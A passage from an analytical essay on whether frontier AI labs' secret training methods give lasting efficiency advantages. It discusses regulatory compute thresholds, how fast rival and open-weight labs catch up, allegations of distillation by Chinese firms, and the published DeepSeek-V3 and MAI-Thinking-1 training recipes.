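EU law lets the European Commission change its compute threshold as algorithms improve, and designate a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. But to set a new threshold in advance, the Commission needs to know how much efficiency has improved at the companies with the best methods. The training-data summaries that EU law requires do not contain this information. If the Commission relies on published recipes, it will set the threshold too high for any company with a large secret advantage.

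A limit on loss would partly solve the problem, because a model with a loss of 0.76 would be treated the same whether training took 10^26 FLOPs or 10^24. The commentator Tenobrus, also quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute for this reason. But a legal limit would need a shared, secret test text and a common unit, and it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Compute thresholds at least count the operations used in that stage.

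California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether the state should change its definition of a frontier model. To convert 10^26 FLOPs into an equivalent threshold for current methods, the department would need a compute-equivalent gain measured on a frontier company's own models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published one.

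## How quickly other developers catch up, and what that says about secret methods

Other developers catch up with the leading companies within months, which suggests that the leaders' secret methods don't give them a large and lasting advantage. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January. The average gap was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

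Most other tests show a longer lag. The next table adds results from Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*; the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026); and the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) timed how long open models took to beat particular closed ones.

| Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
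| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| SemiAnalysis's benchmarks for AI agents | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leading developers than they are. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests by SemiAnalysis, whose staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the ease with which developers can train on tasks that resemble public benchmarks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 well below the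 newest frontier models.

The lag is also measured between public releases, but a company starts using a secret method before it releases the model. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. For Anthropic's recent models, Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February. With a delay of that length, a follower that releases its model four months after the leader, and as soon as training ends, could be nearly eight months behind in its methods.

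### Patel's argument from catching up

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses the four-month figure to argue that data matter more than training tricks. He posted the essay in June under the title "The sample efficiency black hole". The argument has four steps:

1. Open-weight developers, and others that had been behind, catch up to within months of the frontier.
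2. They can collect data by questioning a leading model through its public interface and training on the answers.
3. They cannot extract hyperparameters, training tricks or small improvements to the architecture in this way.
4. If those hidden details drove most progress, catching up would be harder than it is, so data must drive most of it.

Patel uses "data" to mean much more than a pretraining corpus, including demonstrations by paid experts and the successful attempts a model produces during reinforcement learning. His conclusion fits Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, in which newer corpora saved more compute than newer recipes, but it covers a different and wider range of data.

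The fourth step does not follow from the second and third. A model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its training recipe. If a company uses a secret optimizer to train a better model, a rival that trains on that model's answers gets some of the benefit without learning about the optimizer. Successful distillation therefore does not show that the teacher's advantage came from its data.

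Developers trying to catch up also cannot recover training data, such as Anthropic's scanned books or OpenAI's user conversations, by asking a model ordinary questions through its interface. They get new text that reflects some of what the model learned from that data.

### How methods spread without an interface

Patel's third step is correct about interfaces, but a training method can reach a rival in other ways. Researchers change employers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. Developers also publish their methods, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did with their learning-rate schedules. Others rediscover undisclosed methods, sometimes knowing only that they work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI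 released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

Developers can also catch up by building on models with open weights. According to *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, some people attribute China's quick progress to DeepSeek supplying a strong base model, to which other laboratories add post-training. Those laboratories inherit the effects of DeepSeek's initialisation, learning-rate schedule and training data without reproducing them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several American companies also now sell products built on Chinese open models.

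Staff moves probably help Chinese companies less than American ones. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. The leading companies also learn from their rivals' papers, so copying explains less of the short lag than it would if only the followers copied.

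Meta recruited heavily after its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025. In April 2026 its closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. This case cannot show how much the new staff's knowledge contributed, because Meta also had a great deal of compute and its score is uncertain by several points either way.

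The developers catching up also have compute, although much less than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOPs and scored 148.2, while GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 and scored 150.0. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score with about an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

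Other developers could also stay close behind the leaders without learning any of their secrets. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, sees a steady lag of about six months and had expected the leaders' much greater resources to widen it. He wonders whether the lag has held steady because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. If so, ten times the compute would bring a fairly small improvement, and a secret method equivalent to tripling compute would bring an even smaller one.

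The timing suggests that other developers already know most of what they need to catch up. A large pretraining run takes about three months. If a developer started one only after seeing a rival's new model and caught up within four months, it would have about a month for everything else. Most followers must therefore have had a working recipe and corpus before the rival's release. They can add text distilled from the rival's model afterwards, because post-training a finished base model is much quicker than pretraining.

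### The evidence on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They say Moonshot drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3.

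The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, by the agencies' account, Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies spread requests over many accounts and went through resellers that removed identifying information. Some asked models to narrate the reasoning behind their earlier answers, to obtain reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data.

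The accusations are specific about which company used which models, so they are hard to dismiss as general suspicion. They are much weaker evidence of how much the outputs helped, because the press accounts give no estimate of how well any of the accused companies' models would have performed without them.

Chinese officials dispute the charge of wrongdoing more than the claim that Chinese developers distil US models. When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, CNA's *Beijing says US firms train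 AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own research.

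Public experiments give a rough idea of what distillation can do. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the output of R1, its reasoning model. Epoch AI compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
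| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of the teacher's mathematical ability, but it scored less than half as high as the teacher on the science questions, which require more knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of tasks several-fold, probably less than the tenfold gap that many followers face.

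Lambert argues that distillation explains only part of how quickly other developers catch up. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which he thinks could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But that is about a third of one percent of a 30-trillion-token pretraining corpus, so the developer still has to assemble the rest and train on it well. Lambert also points out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and followers have to build the system for that themselves.

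### Two developers that published their recipes

DeepSeek and Microsoft have both described how they trained a model that came fairly close to the frontier. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In June 2026, *MAI-Thinking-1* described the first reasoning model from Microsoft's own laboratory, Microsoft AI. Both models are mixture-of-experts models with a similar number of active parameters, which makes their settings easy to compare.

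| | DeepSeek-V3 | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active and total parameters | 37 billion; 671 billion | 35 billion; about 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33.6 trillion |
| Description of the data | Little beyond size and emphasis | Share and repetition of each type; no list of suppliers |
| Standard deviation of starting weights | 0.006 | 0.02, with some layers scaled down |
| Peak learning rate | 2.2 × 10^(−4) | 2.0 × 10^(−4) |
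| Main schedule | Constant for 10 trillion tokens, then cosine to a tenth | Cosine to a tenth over 30 trillion tokens |
| Compute before post-training (6ND) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOPs |

The peak learning rates are almost the same. The scale of the starting weights differs by more than a factor of three, even though the networks are about equally wide. Both models trained successfully, which fits the earlier evidence that normalisation makes a Transformer tolerant of its starting scale. Neither company seems to have needed an unusual value for either setting.

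Microsoft AI found some less obvious improvements. In an untrained network, attention gives nearly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so it adds nearly the same average to every position. This makes the tokens look alike, so the model sends too many of them to the same experts. Microsoft avoided this by setting the output of every attention layer to zero at the start of training. In one example, the busiest expert's load fell from almost four times the average to 1.6 times. Microsoft reports that this improved efficiency but gives no figure.

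The learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak because a deeper decay gave worse results after reinforcement learning. Bergsma and colleagues had found that decaying to zero gave the lowest pretraining loss. Both findings could be right, in which case a rival that optimised its schedule for pretraining loss alone would get worse results after reinforcement learning. Outsiders would have trouble discovering this from small pretraining experiments.

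The data took much more work. Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose the proportions of its training mixture and ended with 55 percent code. In an earlier generation of models, a mixture with extra science and engineering text looked better in small tests. When Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, the code-heavy mixture overtook it halfway through, even on science. The team suspects that two sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture, helped small models but ran out of new information for large ones. Microsoft published this finding but withheld the full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

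DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's combined benchmarks for that period, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. OpenAI had since released a more capable model, o1. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek's report describes post-training data generated by its own models, but the US agencies say the company had been distilling American models since late 2024, so its efficiency may partly reflect other companies' compute.

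MAI-Thinking-1 is a better test of Patel's argument. Microsoft says it used no distillation from other companies' models, kept text written by language models out of pretraining and tried to remove any that its sources contained. It used a small Qwen model to find near-duplicates, but not to write training text. Microsoft says the model is competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. If MAI-Thinking-1 does match Sonnet 4.6, Microsoft was about seven months behind the frontier.

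So a developer can come within months of the leaders without distilling their models. Moonshot, which the US agencies accuse of heavy distillation, reached 151.6 with Kimi K2.6 two months earlier, so distillation may have saved it some time or money. But Microsoft is not a typical follower, because it has been OpenAI's partner for years and may have learned from the partnership. The compute figure above also leaves out reinforcement learning.

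### Which secrets last

General ideas seem to spread fastest. Once o1 had shown that reasoning models worked, other laboratories knew what to look for. Basic settings for initialisation and learning rates also do not stay secret, since two developers near the frontier have published ordinary values that work. A company could still have better settings for runs ten times larger, because few rivals can afford to test at that scale.

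As long as a company sells access to a model, other developers can use that access to copy some of its abilities. The company can prevent this by keeping its best model internal, as Anthropic currently does with its most capable system, but it then gives up the revenue.

An advantage from a collection of text can last much longer than one from a secret method. A rival can immediately copy the proportions in Microsoft's mixture, but it would have to obtain its own licences, crawl and books. Lessons from large failed experiments also spread slowly. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have a lot to find out for themselves despite published and leaked methods.

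This partly reverses Patel's conclusion. Data may well drive most progress, but a corpus is harder to copy than a learning-rate schedule. Other developers can, however, copy some of the behaviour that a leading developer's data produced at little expense.

### How much a short lag can hide

A short lag limits how much the leaders' secrets can be worth at any one time, but the limit depends on compute and distillation. Let s be the efficiency advantage of a leader's private methods and data together, r the ratio of its training compute to the follower's, and d the follower's gain from distillation. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G a year, a follower m months behind has an effective compute smaller by a factor of G^(m/12). Therefore

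s·r/d = G^(m/12), or s = d·G^(m/12)/r

Suppose that frontier compute triples each year and efficiency improves sixfold, as in Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, so that G is 18. With a leader that uses ten times the follower's compute, the formula gives these values of s:

| Lag | No distillation | Distillation gain of 3 | Distillation gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 8 months | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

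A value below 1 means the follower's own methods are better than the leader's. If distillation gives a threefold gain, the leader's secrets are worth at most about a factor of 2. Anthropic says outsiders usually overestimate its compute, and if the leader used only five times as much compute as the follower, every figure in the table would double. The formula also treats post-training as extra compute, so these values are only a rough guide.

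Secret methods can add up to a large efficiency gain over the years even if they never put a company far ahead of its rivals. Suppose a company finds a new method every four months that doubles its efficiency, and rivals copy each one four months later. The company is never more than four months, or a factor of 2, ahead. Yet over a year its discoveries make training eight times as efficient, first for the company and then for everyone else.
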